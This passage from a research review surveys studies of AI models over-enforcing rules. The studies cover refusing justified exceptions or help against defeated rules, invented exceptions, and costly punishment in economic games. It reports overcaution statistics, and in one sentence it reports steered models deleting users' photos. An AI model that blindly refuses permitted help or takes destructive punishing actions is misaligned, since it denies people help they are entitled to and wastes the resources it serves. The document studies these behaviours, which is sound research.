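| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o learned much more from 50 explanations than from 303 bare answers. Gemini did slightly better with bare answers. The researchers' claim that explanations were critical therefore rests only on GPT-4o's results. Those results cover only part of the experiment, because OpenAI's system rejected the training data for at least half of the scenarios.

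The improvement on new scenarios is more impressive, because a model trained on flour prices also became more like people when deciding about loans or late essays. It could have done this just by granting more exceptions, so the researchers checked whether its refusals still depended on how serious the breach was, as people's did, and found that they did.

Even so, this training teaches a model to decide as ordinary Americans do. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals might follow policy more closely, and that strictness may be better where an exception would have serious legal consequences or affect many other people. If people make exceptions out of sympathy, a model trained on their answers will learn to do that too.

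### Helping someone break a bad rule

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, looked at the problem from the side of the person who wants to break a rule. They used Gemini 3 Pro to write 1,290 requests for help, each from a user who describes a situation and asks how to do something that a rule forbids. In 209 of them, the control cases, the rule is sound and the user has no good excuse. In the rest there is a strong reason not to comply, and the paper calls such rules "defeated". The reasons fall into four families, which together with the controls make five:

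- The authority has no right to make the rule, as when a military junta imposes a curfew.
- The rule itself is unjust or pointless. A town might make residents sort their recycling into five categories although all of it goes to the same landfill.
- Officials apply the rule unfairly, for instance by fining one street vendor and ignoring dozens of others.
- The rule is sound, but this person has a good reason to break it, such as a hiker who crosses private farmland at nightfall because a flood has washed out the only path.

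Only some of these reasons concern a rule's purpose. Sorting rubbish achieves nothing if it all goes to a landfill, but a junta's curfew might achieve its stated purpose.

The researchers tested 18 configurations from seven model families, counting a model with and without its reasoning mode as two. The models refused 75.4 per cent of the requests about defeated rules and helped with the other 24.6 per cent. They helped with only 4.2 per cent of requests to evade sound rules, so they took some account of whether a rule should be followed. The table shows some of the models.

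| Model | Helped evade a sound rule | Helped evade a defeated rule | Helped evade a defeated rule, no dangerous knowledge needed | Refused on a defeated rule without discussing the reason or citing a separate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 33.5% | 58.0% | 83.3% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 38.8% | 64.3% | 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 33.1% | 50.2% | 2.3% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 3.8% | 32.3% | 53.0% | 0.5% |
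| GLM-5 | 3.3% | 26.0% | 44.7% | 9.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.5% | 13.1% | 24.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 0.0% | 9.7% | 18.8% | 12.4% |

Grok-4 helped most often, but it also helped a third of the people who wanted to evade a sound rule. All five GPT-5.4 configurations helped people evade fewer than 11 per cent of the defeated rules. The full-size GPT-5.4 did so for 9.9 per cent without reasoning, and turning reasoning on made no difference.

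Many refusals may have had another cause, since more than half of the requests called for knowledge that could do serious harm elsewhere, such as how to defeat a lock or an alarm. When Pattison and colleagues excluded those requests, models still refused 59.6 per cent of the time. The researchers also counted a reply as a refusal if it offered sympathy and suggested a lawyer but left the user unable to do what they had asked about, although seeing a lawyer may have been the better option for some users.

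The models discussed the reason against the rule in 57.5 per cent of their responses to defeated-rule cases, and in 56.5 per cent of their refusals. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models often see that a rule is questionable and refuse anyway. This is the most direct evidence that recognising a problem with a rule doesn't lead a model to act on it, but GPT-5.4 classified the responses, and human reviewers found that it reported such discussion too often. It also counted responses that considered the objection and then sided with the rule, so the figures don't show how often models agreed with the objection.

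A model can have its own reasons for refusing. In one example, a youth counsellor wanted to delete a record showing that a boy was gay, because church elders would see it and call his violent father. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the danger to the boy but refused, partly because a missing record could hurt his case if the abuse later came to light. That decision may be wrong, but it isn't blind. The last column of the table measures blindness more strictly, and its figures range from 0.5 per cent to 33.7 per cent across all 18 configurations. The true figures may be higher, since GPT-5.4 also too often found that a model had cited a separate harm.

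Refusing to help a rule-breaker differs from punishing one. In another case, volunteers who leave water in the desert for refugees wanted to disable a truck's GPS tracker because the authorities had begun seizing their vehicles. GPT-5.4 Mini refused to help and suggested civil liberties organisations, but it did not report the volunteers, fine them or take the truck. A model might refuse this request and also refuse an order to seize the truck, so the 75.4 per cent is not a rate of over-enforcement. The shirt scenario is closer to punishment, because the model controls the refund and its refusal costs the customer money.

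Widespread refusals could still make bad rules harder to escape. Pattison and colleagues point out that people used to share ways around such rules in public forums. If they ask chatbots instead and the chatbots refuse, that shared store of advice will stop growing.

### Exceptions that someone has written down

Professional codes often list their own exceptions. A doctor must normally be open with a patient, for instance, but British medical guidance allows the doctor to withhold information that would itself cause the patient serious harm. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) used such codes in *CONTEXTADAPT* to write 107 scenarios about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. Twenty-four of the scenarios tested an exception. The exception applied in some of these, did not apply in others, and was borderline in a few.

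Twelve models answered each scenario ten times, and a panel of three models compared the answers with the codes. In 3.5 per cent of the relevant responses, models failed to use an exception that applied, and in 1.3 per cent they used one that did not. Both errors were rare, but models were more often too strict. The results on exceptions come from only 24 scenarios, so they depend heavily on which scenarios the researchers chose. Removing one of the ten templates behind the benchmark could change whether models did worse on exceptions than on ordinary rules. No doctor, lawyer or other professional checked the answers.

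Another part of the study suggests that some models invent exceptions more readily when a case sounds serious. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi wrote low-stakes and high-stakes versions of the same situations, with the code requiring the same decision in both. In the medical confidentiality cases, the doctor should have kept the secret in both versions. Ten of the 12 models did worse when the stakes were high. The score of Google's Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5 to 30 per cent because it tended to disclose information when the possible harm sounded grave. A patient could therefore lose the rule's protection even when no recognised exception applied.

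A written exception also doesn't help if the model can't find it. *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on long scenarios with a list of 200 rules, of which five mattered. One rule required consent before a contract could pass to someone else, except when it passed to an affiliated company. Models correctly applied 34.6 per cent of the rules with exceptions, the lowest rate among six types of rule. The highest rate was only 42.7 per cent, so the whole test was very hard, and rules with exceptions were only a little harder than the rest.

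The models mostly had difficulty finding the right rules and combining them. In 72 per cent of answers, the model missed at least one relevant rule, and scores fell steeply as the chain of reasoning grew longer. Yu and colleagues had also switched off the models' reasoning modes wherever they could. The low scores are therefore evidence that models lose track of exceptions in a large rulebook, but little evidence of whether they would be willing to grant an exception they had found.

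### Why the results differ so much

A model that applies an exception written into a policy is still following the policy, just as a doctor who withholds harmful information under the medical code is following the code. The shirt company's policy didn't cover shirts that arrived torn, so a model could accept the return only by departing from its instructions. A model that never makes an exception of its own could therefore do very well on Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's test and very badly on the shirt case. At the restaurant, it would admit the guide dog only if the "No dogs" sign added "except guide dogs".

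The age of the models can't explain the whole difference, because Llama 4 Scout was tested in both studies. In one, it acted as the professional codes required 96.7 per cent of the time overall. In the other, by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues, it was one of the Meta models, which as a group refused significantly more often than people in 55 of the 60 cases.

Who is asking also matters. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi told the model that it was the professional and had to decide. In *Blind Refusal*, an unknown user with something to gain described the situation, and the model had no way to check the story. Pattison and colleagues made sure that each story gave a strong reason to break the rule, but in real life some people with good stories are lying, and a model that helps everyone with a good story will help them too. This may justify some refusals in *Blind Refusal*, but it can't justify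 rejecting the torn shirt, because the scenario stated as fact that the shirt arrived damaged.

The studies also use different standards for a correct answer. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues used the choices of ordinary people, and Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi used professional codes. Pattison and colleagues counted helping as correct whenever a rule was defeated and the injustice was obvious, while Yu and colleagues used answers generated by another model and checked by people. A cautious reply that refers the user to a lawyer counts as a failure in one study and might earn half marks in another. The percentages therefore don't measure a single tendency to over-enforce. The best direct evidence of such a tendency comes from the shirt and similar cases, and those results are for old models.

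### How two developers instruct their models

Developers have to decide how far a model may use its own judgement about the rules they give it. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. A model that knows the reason for a rule is more likely to handle an unforeseen case well. It also has more opportunity to justify breaking the rule, as some models may have done with medical confidentiality.

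Microsoft's approach puts more weight on staying within the rules. In September 2026 it released a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which limits how the company's own models behave (Gibson, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, 2026). Under the draft, a model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described the code to Reuters as a kind of constitution for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

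The case for Microsoft's approach is that a model can misjudge when a rule has stopped serving its purpose, and people will find it hard to control a model that acts on such mistakes. A failed task does little damage if someone notices and fixes it. The customer with the torn shirt would wait a day for a supervisor to approve the refund, but would lose the money if no supervisor saw the case.

The two approaches may be closer in practice than they seem. Anthropic also tells Claude to put safety first in most conflicts, which includes not undermining appropriate human oversight. And granting an exception doesn't always mean working around a rule. If the shirt company authorises its agent to make exceptions for goods that arrive damaged, the agent can accept the return under either document. The decision is harder when the employer never said whether the agent may make exceptions.

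Little evidence yet shows which approach handles that case better. Two Claude models were among the best in Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's study, at 97.5 and 97.9 per cent overall, but Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 97.6 per cent. The researchers decline to credit Anthropic's training method, since both models come from one company and may have done well for other reasons. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training at the time of publication, and it plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

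## Paying to punish unfairness as a bystander

A shop's AI agent gives up nothing when it refuses to take back a torn shirt, so its refusals don't show how much it would sacrifice to uphold a rule. Economists measure this in people with the third-party punishment game, in which one player treats another unfairly and a bystander who lost nothing can spend some of their own money to punish the offender. When researchers put AI models in the bystander's place, most punished more readily than people did and responded less to the price of punishing and the size of the offence.

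### How people play the game

Fehr and Fischbacher set out the standard version of this experiment in *Third-party punishment and social norms* (2004). One player, the divider, had 100 points and could give up to 50 of them to a second player who had none. A bystander with 50 points then decided how many to spend on punishment, and each point spent took 3 from the divider. The players were anonymous, interacted only once and exchanged their points for money, so a selfish bystander would never have punished anyone.

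About 60 per cent of the 22 bystanders punished dividers who gave less than half, and they punished more heavily the less the divider gave. They spent an average of 14 points punishing a divider who gave nothing, which took 42 points from that divider, and almost nothing on one who gave half. Dividers lost about 8.4 points to punishment for every 10 they held back, so they still earned slightly more by giving less.

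In another of Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments, bystanders watched two players who could each keep 10 points or give them to the other player, who would then receive 30. About 46 per cent of bystanders punished a player who kept the points when the other player gave theirs, but only 21 per cent did so when both players kept them. Fehr and Fischbacher also let victims punish, and victims punished more severely than bystanders did.

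### A thousand people and four models

*Outraged AI* used a simpler version. Two players earn 30 points together, and one of them divides the points equally or in their own favour, from 16:14 to 20:10. The bystander has 10 points and is told the cost of punishing the divider, which varies from 0 to 9 points. Punishing takes away everything the divider earned, while the other player keeps their share. Each bystander makes 60 decisions, one for each combination of the six divisions and ten costs.

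The main experiment had 1,017 human bystanders and 4,068 LLM agents, 1,017 for each of four models. GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 answered directly, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering. A follow-up with 142 more people brought the human total to 1,159.

The researchers compared the odds of punishing, which are the chance of punishing divided by the chance of accepting. If a person would punish half the time, an AI model with odds 11.7 times as high would punish 92 per cent of the time, which is less than twice as often. The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict each bystander's decisions and estimated how much reported emotion and cost raised or lowered the likelihood of punishing. A negative figure for cost means that bystanders were less likely to punish when it cost more.

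| Bystander | Odds of punishing, relative to people | Chance of punishing where a person's is 50% | Influence of emotion | Influence of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 50% | 0.19 | −0.29 |
| o3-mini | 11.7 | 92% | 0.57 | −0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.8 | 97% | 0.08 | +0.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.9 | 98% | 0.56 | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | unclear | almost 100% | 0.44 | −0.09 |

The paper reports odds of 8.4 for DeepSeek-V3, but the corresponding regression coefficient, 18.33, implies odds in the tens of millions, so the printed figure is probably missing its exponent. Estimates that large usually arise when one of the two outcomes is very rare, so the safest reading is that DeepSeek-V3 punished nearly every unfair division.

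People punished more often as the division became less equal. The models' punishment rates jumped between 15:15 and 16:14 and then stayed high up to 20:10, so a divider who took one extra point was punished about as often as one who took five. The cost of punishing affected the models' decisions less than people's, and GPT-3.5 punished more often when punishing cost more.

### What one punishment destroys

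Suppose the divider takes 16 points and leaves 14, and punishing costs the bystander 9. If the bystander accepts the split, the three players have 16, 14 and 10 points, or 40 in total. If the bystander punishes, they have 0, 14 and 1, or 15 in total. Punishing a divider who took 1 point more than an equal share therefore destroys 25 points.

The punishment hasn't made the players more equal either. It widened the gap between the two who earned the points from 2 to 14. The same calculation for the other divisions shows that punishing never narrows this gap.

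| Division | Gap before punishing | Gap after punishing | Points destroyed if punishing is free | Points destroyed if it costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16:14 | 2 | 14 | 16 | 25 |
| 17:13 | 4 | 13 | 17 | 26 |
| 18:12 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 27 |
| 19:11 | 8 | 11 | 19 | 28 |
| 20:10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 29 |

The rules of the game cause part of the waste. Fehr and Fischbacher's bystanders could take a few points from a slightly selfish divider, but those in *Outraged AI* had to take everything or nothing. A person who thinks a 16:14 division deserves a small fine cannot impose one and so may accept the division, whereas the models mostly took everything.

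### Strictness without a goal

Punishment could still be worth paying for if it made the divider behave better later. The social theorist Elster (2005) notes that someone who punishes a stranger in a one-off game cannot gain from the stranger's improved behaviour, although other people who meet the stranger later might. *Outraged AI* told its bystanders that every trial involved a new, unrelated pair of players. Unlike players who punish members of their own group over many rounds, these bystanders had no later round in which to see a punished divider share more fairly.

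Punishing prevents no harm here, so its net benefit is negative in every trial, even when the punisher gives up nothing. By that standard people over-enforced too, though less often than the models. People who think offenders deserve to suffer wouldn't count the divider's loss against punishing, but most of them also think a punishment should fit the offence, and it is hard to argue that taking 16 points fits the offence of taking 1 too many.

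The experiment therefore shows that these models were insensitive to the unfairness of a division and the cost of punishing it. It doesn't show that they would defeat a group's goal, because the researchers never gave the group one. It would be much stronger evidence of that if an agent knew its task was to preserve the group's points and still destroyed 25 of them over a 16:14 division. The game also had no written rule against unequal divisions, so there was no conflict between a rule's wording and its purpose, as there is in the guide dog case.

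People could exchange each point for only 0.01 yuan, and they still punished less as the cost rose. The models had nothing real to lose, because the cost was only a number in the prompt. This is a reason not to read their choices as generosity or self-sacrifice, but it doesn't make them irrelevant to real enforcement. An agent managing a company's money would also see the cost of a punishment as a number in a prompt, and the company would pay it.

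Anagnou and Salge suggest that rigid enforcement could come from the payoffs, the models' training or the wording of the prompts. The payoffs can't explain the bystander's behaviour here, because the bystander never ends up with fewer points by accepting than by punishing.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that people did not object when a model acting on their behalf enforced fairness as the responder. But a responder rejects an offer made to itself, so this finding may not extend to a bystander who confiscates a stranger's earnings.

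### Asking for an emotion first

Before each decision in the main experiment, people and models rated how positive or negative their emotion was and how intense it was, each from −100 to +100. Negative ratings were more strongly correlated with punishment in three of the four models than in people. After controlling for cost, the correlation between more positive ratings and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini and −0.19 for people. The exception was GPT-3.5, at −0.10, which reported negative emotions even after equal divisions.

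To find out whether the ratings affected the decisions, the researchers ran the models again without asking about emotion. Asking had raised punishment in all four models. In people, it roughly doubled the odds of punishing. The effect on o3-mini was about the same size, while the odds for the other three models rose by a further factor:

- 2.8 for DeepSeek-R1
- 5.5 for DeepSeek-V3
- about 86 for GPT-3.5

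Asking the models to describe their reaction first also made them more likely to punish slightly unfair divisions and less sensitive to the cost of punishing. A company that tells its AI moderator to describe its reaction to a post before deciding on a penalty could therefore unintentionally make its penalties harsher.

Some of the difference between people and models in these figures may come from the divisions they saw. The models judged the same divisions as before, in which the worse-off player received at least a third of the money. The 76 people in this part of the study saw much more unequal ones, in which that player received between 10 and 23 per cent.

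Another 66 people solved simple sums and reported the answers on the same kind of grid. This did not change how often they punished, so the emotional content of the question seems to matter in people. The paper gives no equivalent result for the models. Asking for any two numbers might have changed the models' decisions, although asking about emotions is the more likely cause.

The researchers conclude that the models' decisions may arise from "an intermediate emotional state", but a simpler explanation also fits the results. Once a model has written that its emotion is −60, a decision to punish is a more natural continuation of the text than a decision to accept. The experiment shows that the report affects the decision, but the results would be the same if the report were only text, with no emotional state behind it.

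Researchers can test this better with steering, which changes a model's internal activity directly. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models read about cases of negligence, such as careless driving, and rated how much blame and punishment the person deserved. Steering the models towards anger tended to raise both ratings when thinking mode was on. With thinking off, the effect in some models shrank, disappeared or reversed. Internal activity corresponding to anger can therefore affect these models' punishment ratings without any emotional words in the prompt, but not reliably.

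Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, found a pattern of internal activity associated with pain in 25 openly downloadable models. It responded to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering, whereas the patterns for fear and negative emotion did the opposite. The fear and negative emotion patterns are therefore a closer match for a bystander, who reacts to what happens to somebody else. The patterns can also influence behaviour. Steered or retrained Qwen 2.5 models pressed buttons that deleted a user's photos or a model's own weights in 51 to 94 per cent of trials, compared with 0 to 5 per cent for unsteered models.

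Neither study looked inside a model during the bystander game. Researchers could test whether the anger pattern contributes to punishment there by measuring it while a model reads about a 16:14 division, without asking for a self-report, and then suppressing it to see whether the model punishes less. Even a positive result would show only that the pattern has some of the effects that anger has in people, not that the model feels anything.

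### Borrowed personalities

Each agent in *Outraged AI* played one of the 1,017 human participants, based on a prompt that gave the person's age, gender and psychological test scores, including how strongly they reacted to injustice. The models behaved more like people with these personas than without them, and the main results show that they were strict even with the personas.

Personas had a much larger effect in another experiment. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025), GPT-4o watched a player with $10 share none of it. The model could pay $2 to take $6 from that player. Without a persona, it punished every time. With personas, and a prompt to consider what kind of person the other player was, 64.8 per cent of agents punished when a later partner would learn of their choice and 48.9 per cent when nobody would.

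Cross and colleagues interpret the 16-point gap as punishment done for reputation, and the remaining punishment as a sign of intrinsic moral motivation. That is a reasonable hypothesis to test in people, but it is less informative about GPT-4o, because the agents' motives came partly from the prompt. The persona step gave each agent a background and also asked how it weighed fairness against maximising its own payoff, which reminded it that punishing would reduce that payoff. This reminder may have lowered punishment rates as much as the personalities did.

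A company that used a model to enforce its rules would probably not give it the personality of a randomly chosen survey participant, so the results without personas are the better guide to how it would behave. For GPT-4o, those results were the most extreme.

### Two other bystander experiments

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested a more serious offence. Three players started with 100 points each, and one took from another, gaining 30 points while the victim lost 50. The model, as the third player, could pay 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. In a separate game, the model was the victim: it had given a partner 50 points and received nothing back, and could remove 30 of the partner's points for 6 of its own. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model punished.

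| Model | As a bystander | As a victim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98 | 13 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 59 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 81 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 100 | 79 |

These high rates are easier to defend than those in *Outraged AI* because the fine removes exactly what the taker gained, and the prompt calls future interaction "uncertain", so a bystander could reasonably hope to deter another theft. Li and Shirado did not vary the offence or the price of punishing it, so we can't tell from their results whether the models would have punished a smaller theft less often or stopped when punishing became expensive.

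No model in the table punished more often as a victim than as a bystander, and for GPT-4o the difference was very large. Fehr and Fischbacher found that people punish more as victims. The two games are not an exact match, because the bystander saw a theft while the victim had a partner who failed to give. Still, the pattern suggests that GPT-4o was enforcing a view of how others should be treated and hardly retaliating on its own behalf.

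Reasoning lowered bystander punishment in the OpenAI and Google models but not in DeepSeek's, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet punished more with extended thinking on. Lower punishment did not necessarily reflect better judgement, since o1 also shared much less with others than GPT-4o did, and Li and Shirado conclude that it was protecting its own points. An enforcer that is lenient to save its own resources would let serious offences pass as well as trivial ones. In *Outraged AI*, the reasoning models were more sensitive to cost than the other two models, yet DeepSeek-R1 still had far higher odds of punishing than people did.

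*Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mainly studied how unequal policies affect agents' willingness to help others. It also included nearly the same 30-point game as *Outraged AI*, played by five models and 54 people. DeepSeek-V3 again punished unfair divisions often and largely ignored the cost. Qwen 2.5, a small model from Alibaba, rarely punished anyone, so not all language models are this strict.

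The results for GPT-3.5 differ between the two studies. In *Outraged AI*, it was far more punitive than people and punished more as the price rose. Zhou and colleagues found that its overall punishment rate was close to people's, and they rank the GPT models as the most human-like of the five. Different prompts, personas and human participants could all have contributed to the difference. GPT-3.5 doesn't have a single rate of over-enforcement, since its strictness changes this much between two versions of one game.

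The prompt that Zhou and colleagues used may also have encouraged punishment. They called the bystander a "judge", said that an equal division might be fair, described all others as "not absolutely fair", and asked for an emotion rating before the decision. An agent that punished 16:14 and 20:10 alike may just have been following the prompt's distinction between equal and unequal divisions. The study also shares two authors with *Outraged AI*, so the agreement about DeepSeek-V3 is not an independent replication.

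### Newer models

In June and July 2025, *Outraged AI* tested models released between January 2024 and May 2025. Developers have since released several generations of more capable models. No published study appears to have repeated the bystander game on models from 2026, so it is unclear whether newer models also show the jump at 16:14.

The closest recent evidence comes from *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), which tested twelve openly downloadable models in five other games. In one version of the ultimatum game, a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points, so rejecting any lower offer earned more than accepting it. When Bin Tareaf presented a fixed series of offers, only the one model trained for reasoning set its minimum acceptable offer where the payoffs required. Two models moved their minimum part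 of the way, two moved it in the wrong direction, and three never settled on one. Most of these models therefore also had trouble adjusting a punishment to the points they would lose or gain by it. However, they were all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so these results are little guide to how the strongest models of 2026 would behave.

Bin Tareaf also found that swapping the order of two options changed one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points. In Li and Shirado's bystander game, punishing was always Option A. Order can't explain all of their results, since GPT-4o chose Option A only 13 times out of 100 as a victim, but they did not report testing the reverse order. A new experiment could easily do so, and could also let bystanders choose the size of the fine, so that a model could punish a one-point offence without taking everything.

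## Punishment in public goods games

Unlike the one-off bystanders, members of a lasting group can gain from punishing an offender, who may behave better in later rounds. Economists study this with the public goods game, in which players pay into a common pool that benefits everyone, but each player gains by letting the others pay. In groups of people, the option to punish usually raises contributions, though punishing often costs more than the extra contributions are worth. In two studies that gave AI models the standard version of the game, the option often lowered contributions.

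### When a punishment pays for itself

Four players each receive 20 points a round for ten rounds and choose how many to put into a shared pool. Each player, including the contributor, gets 0.4 points for every point in the pool. Contributing 1 point therefore leaves the contributor 0.6 points worse off, but the group gains 0.6 because its members receive 1.6 points in total.

After seeing what everyone contributed, players may punish one another. A player who spends 1 point removes 3 from someone else, so each point spent on punishment destroys 4 points in total. To make up for that, it has to bring about this much in extra contributions:

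*extra contributions needed per point spent = 4 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 6.7 points*

The table shows what happens in a single round when one player free-rides, which means contributing nothing and living off the others.

| What the four players do | Each contributor ends with | Free rider ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | | 20 | 80 |
| Three contribute 20 points, one contributes nothing | 24 | 44 | 116 |
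| The same, and each contributor spends 2 points on punishing the free rider | 22 | 26 | 92 |
| All four contribute 20 points | 32 | | 128 |

A free rider earns 44 points if unpunished and 26 if punished, compared with 32 for contributing. A free rider who expects to be punished again should therefore start to contribute. The punishment costs the group 24 points, and each later round of full contributions recovers 12. The group therefore needs two more rounds to make up the loss, and it cannot do so if it punishes in the last round.

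Punishment also can't produce a net gain when there is little left to gain. If everyone already contributes 19 of their 20 points, a single point spent on punishment destroys more than perfect cooperation could add. Enforcement is most efficient when the threat alone gets players to contribute, because nobody then loses points to punishment. If a group punishes constantly, the threat is probably not deterring anyone.

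Leaving out the free rider's loss, as someone might who thinks offenders deserve to suffer, lowers the figure from 6.7 to 1.7 points.

### What punishment does in groups of people

Fehr and Gächter (1999) reported in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* that players punished free riders heavily, even though they had to give up points to do so and got no material benefit. The further a player fell below the group's standard, the more the others punished that player.

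Punishment raises contributions substantially. Without it, people start by contributing about half their points, then give less each round. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) puts people's average contribution in the final round at about 3 points without punishment and 15.2 with it. An increase of that size across four players would offset about 7 points of punishment per group in that round.

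For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008) ran public goods games with 16 groups of participants around the world. In some places people punished only low contributors, but in others they punished high contributors just as much, and in a few this cancelled the benefit of allowing punishment. Herrmann and colleagues found more punishment of high contributors in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. According to *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, substantial numbers of students in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens paid to punish people more generous than themselves, while students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich quickly learned to cooperate.

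Even well-aimed punishment can leave a group poorer. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) report one of the largest experiments so far, with 7,100 people playing under 360 sets of conditions. These varied 14 features of the game, such as group size and the cost of punishing. On average, the option to punish raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players had, but lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything. The extra contributions alone should have raised efficiency by about 0.07, so the losses from punishing must have been roughly twice the gains.

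That average combines very different results. In one cluster of similar games, punishment cut efficiency from 0.78 to 0.44, and in another it raised efficiency from 0.56 to 0.80. Whether players could talk to one another was the best predictor of how well punishment worked, and it also affected how much a longer game helped. When Alsobay and colleagues repeated the comparison with new conditions and more groups per condition, the average loss was smaller, from 0.72 to 0.68, and could have been due to chance, but results still varied widely. An AI enforcer that punishes as people do would therefore waste resources in many settings. It would do better to work out whether punishment is likely to leave the group it serves better off.

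### Small models that nearly always punished

SILICA, Bin Tareaf's August 2026 benchmark, includes the four-player game with the numbers above. Each round, an agent could spend up to 10 points punishing each of the other players. Eleven of the twelve small models completed enough runs to compare.

The typical model punished in 97 per cent of its runs, and the median amount spent on punishment was 2.5 points per agent per round, excluding the points that targets lost. At this rate, a group of four spends 10 points a round and removes another 30 from the targets. Full cooperation adds only 48 points a round compared with no contributions, so punishment on this scale would use up five sixths of the maximum gain from cooperation.

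To break even, punishment at the median rate would have to raise each agent's contribution by about 16.7 of the 20 available points. That is possible only if agents would otherwise contribute almost nothing. In the runs without punishment, ten of the eleven models contributed at least 8 points in both the first and the last round, and four of them ended at 19 points or more. For those ten, punishing at the median rate would have lost points even if it had made every agent contribute all 20. Only Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the test, had stopped contributing by the end, so punishment could have raised its contributions enough to produce a net gain.

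Contributions did not rise enough to offset the losses from punishment. In four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could test the difference, final-round contributions were lower when agents could punish, in one case by more than 10 points. This comparison was an experiment in which the same model played with and without the option to punish, so it shows that the option caused the drop in those four models.

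Bin Tareaf explains the falls by the punishing itself. The models that spent most on it were the ones whose contributions fell furthest, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across 11 models, where −1 would mean that the two orders matched perfectly. The correlation concerns the change in contributions between the two versions of the game, and not how much the models contributed overall. It is a strong pattern, but nobody assigned the models their levels of spending, so other explanations remain open:

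- Agents may have punished more because contributions were falling.
- A model that contributes a lot has further to fall and may differ in other ways that affect how much it punishes.
- Adding a punishment stage also changes the prompt. Models that react strongly to new text might both spend more and contribute less.
- Seven of the eleven models come from Alibaba's Qwen family, so they provide less independent evidence than eleven unrelated models would.

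Two models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, never punished, and their contributions didn't change when punishment became available. Bin Tareaf treats this as support for the explanation. But without punishment, Qwen3-8B contributed everything and Qwen3-14B exactly half in both the first and last rounds, with no variation between runs. Models this rigid would probably ignore a punishment stage anyway. Fining agents random amounts and measuring their next contributions would test the explanation more directly.

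Never punishing was the right policy for Qwen3-8B, whose groups had no free riders. Qwen3-14B's groups gave up 24 points a round by contributing only half. This apparent under-enforcement would be a mistake only if punishment could have made those agents contribute more, and nothing in the results suggests that it could.

### Punishing the generous

Whether a punishment is over-enforcement also depends on who receives it. Teo studied this in the same game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a model family from 2024. The last column of the table shows how much more punishment an agent received for each extra point it contributed. A positive number means agents punished the generous more than the selfish.

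| Qwen 2.5 model, by billions of parameters | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment per extra point contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | |

Three of the six models punished high contributors more, and only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors. Punishing someone for contributing is the clearest form of over-enforcement, because contributing serves the purpose of the pool. The punishment also gives the target no reason to contribute more.

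People who punish the generous may be taking revenge on cooperators who punished them earlier. The models were not doing this, since the punishment an agent received in one round had almost no bearing on how much it gave out in the next. In the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models, the tendency to punish generous agents was already strong in the first round, before any agent had been punished. Teo concludes that these models punish whoever stands out. The 7-billion model fits that account less well, because it punished low contributors more in the first round and only later shifted toward punishing high ones.

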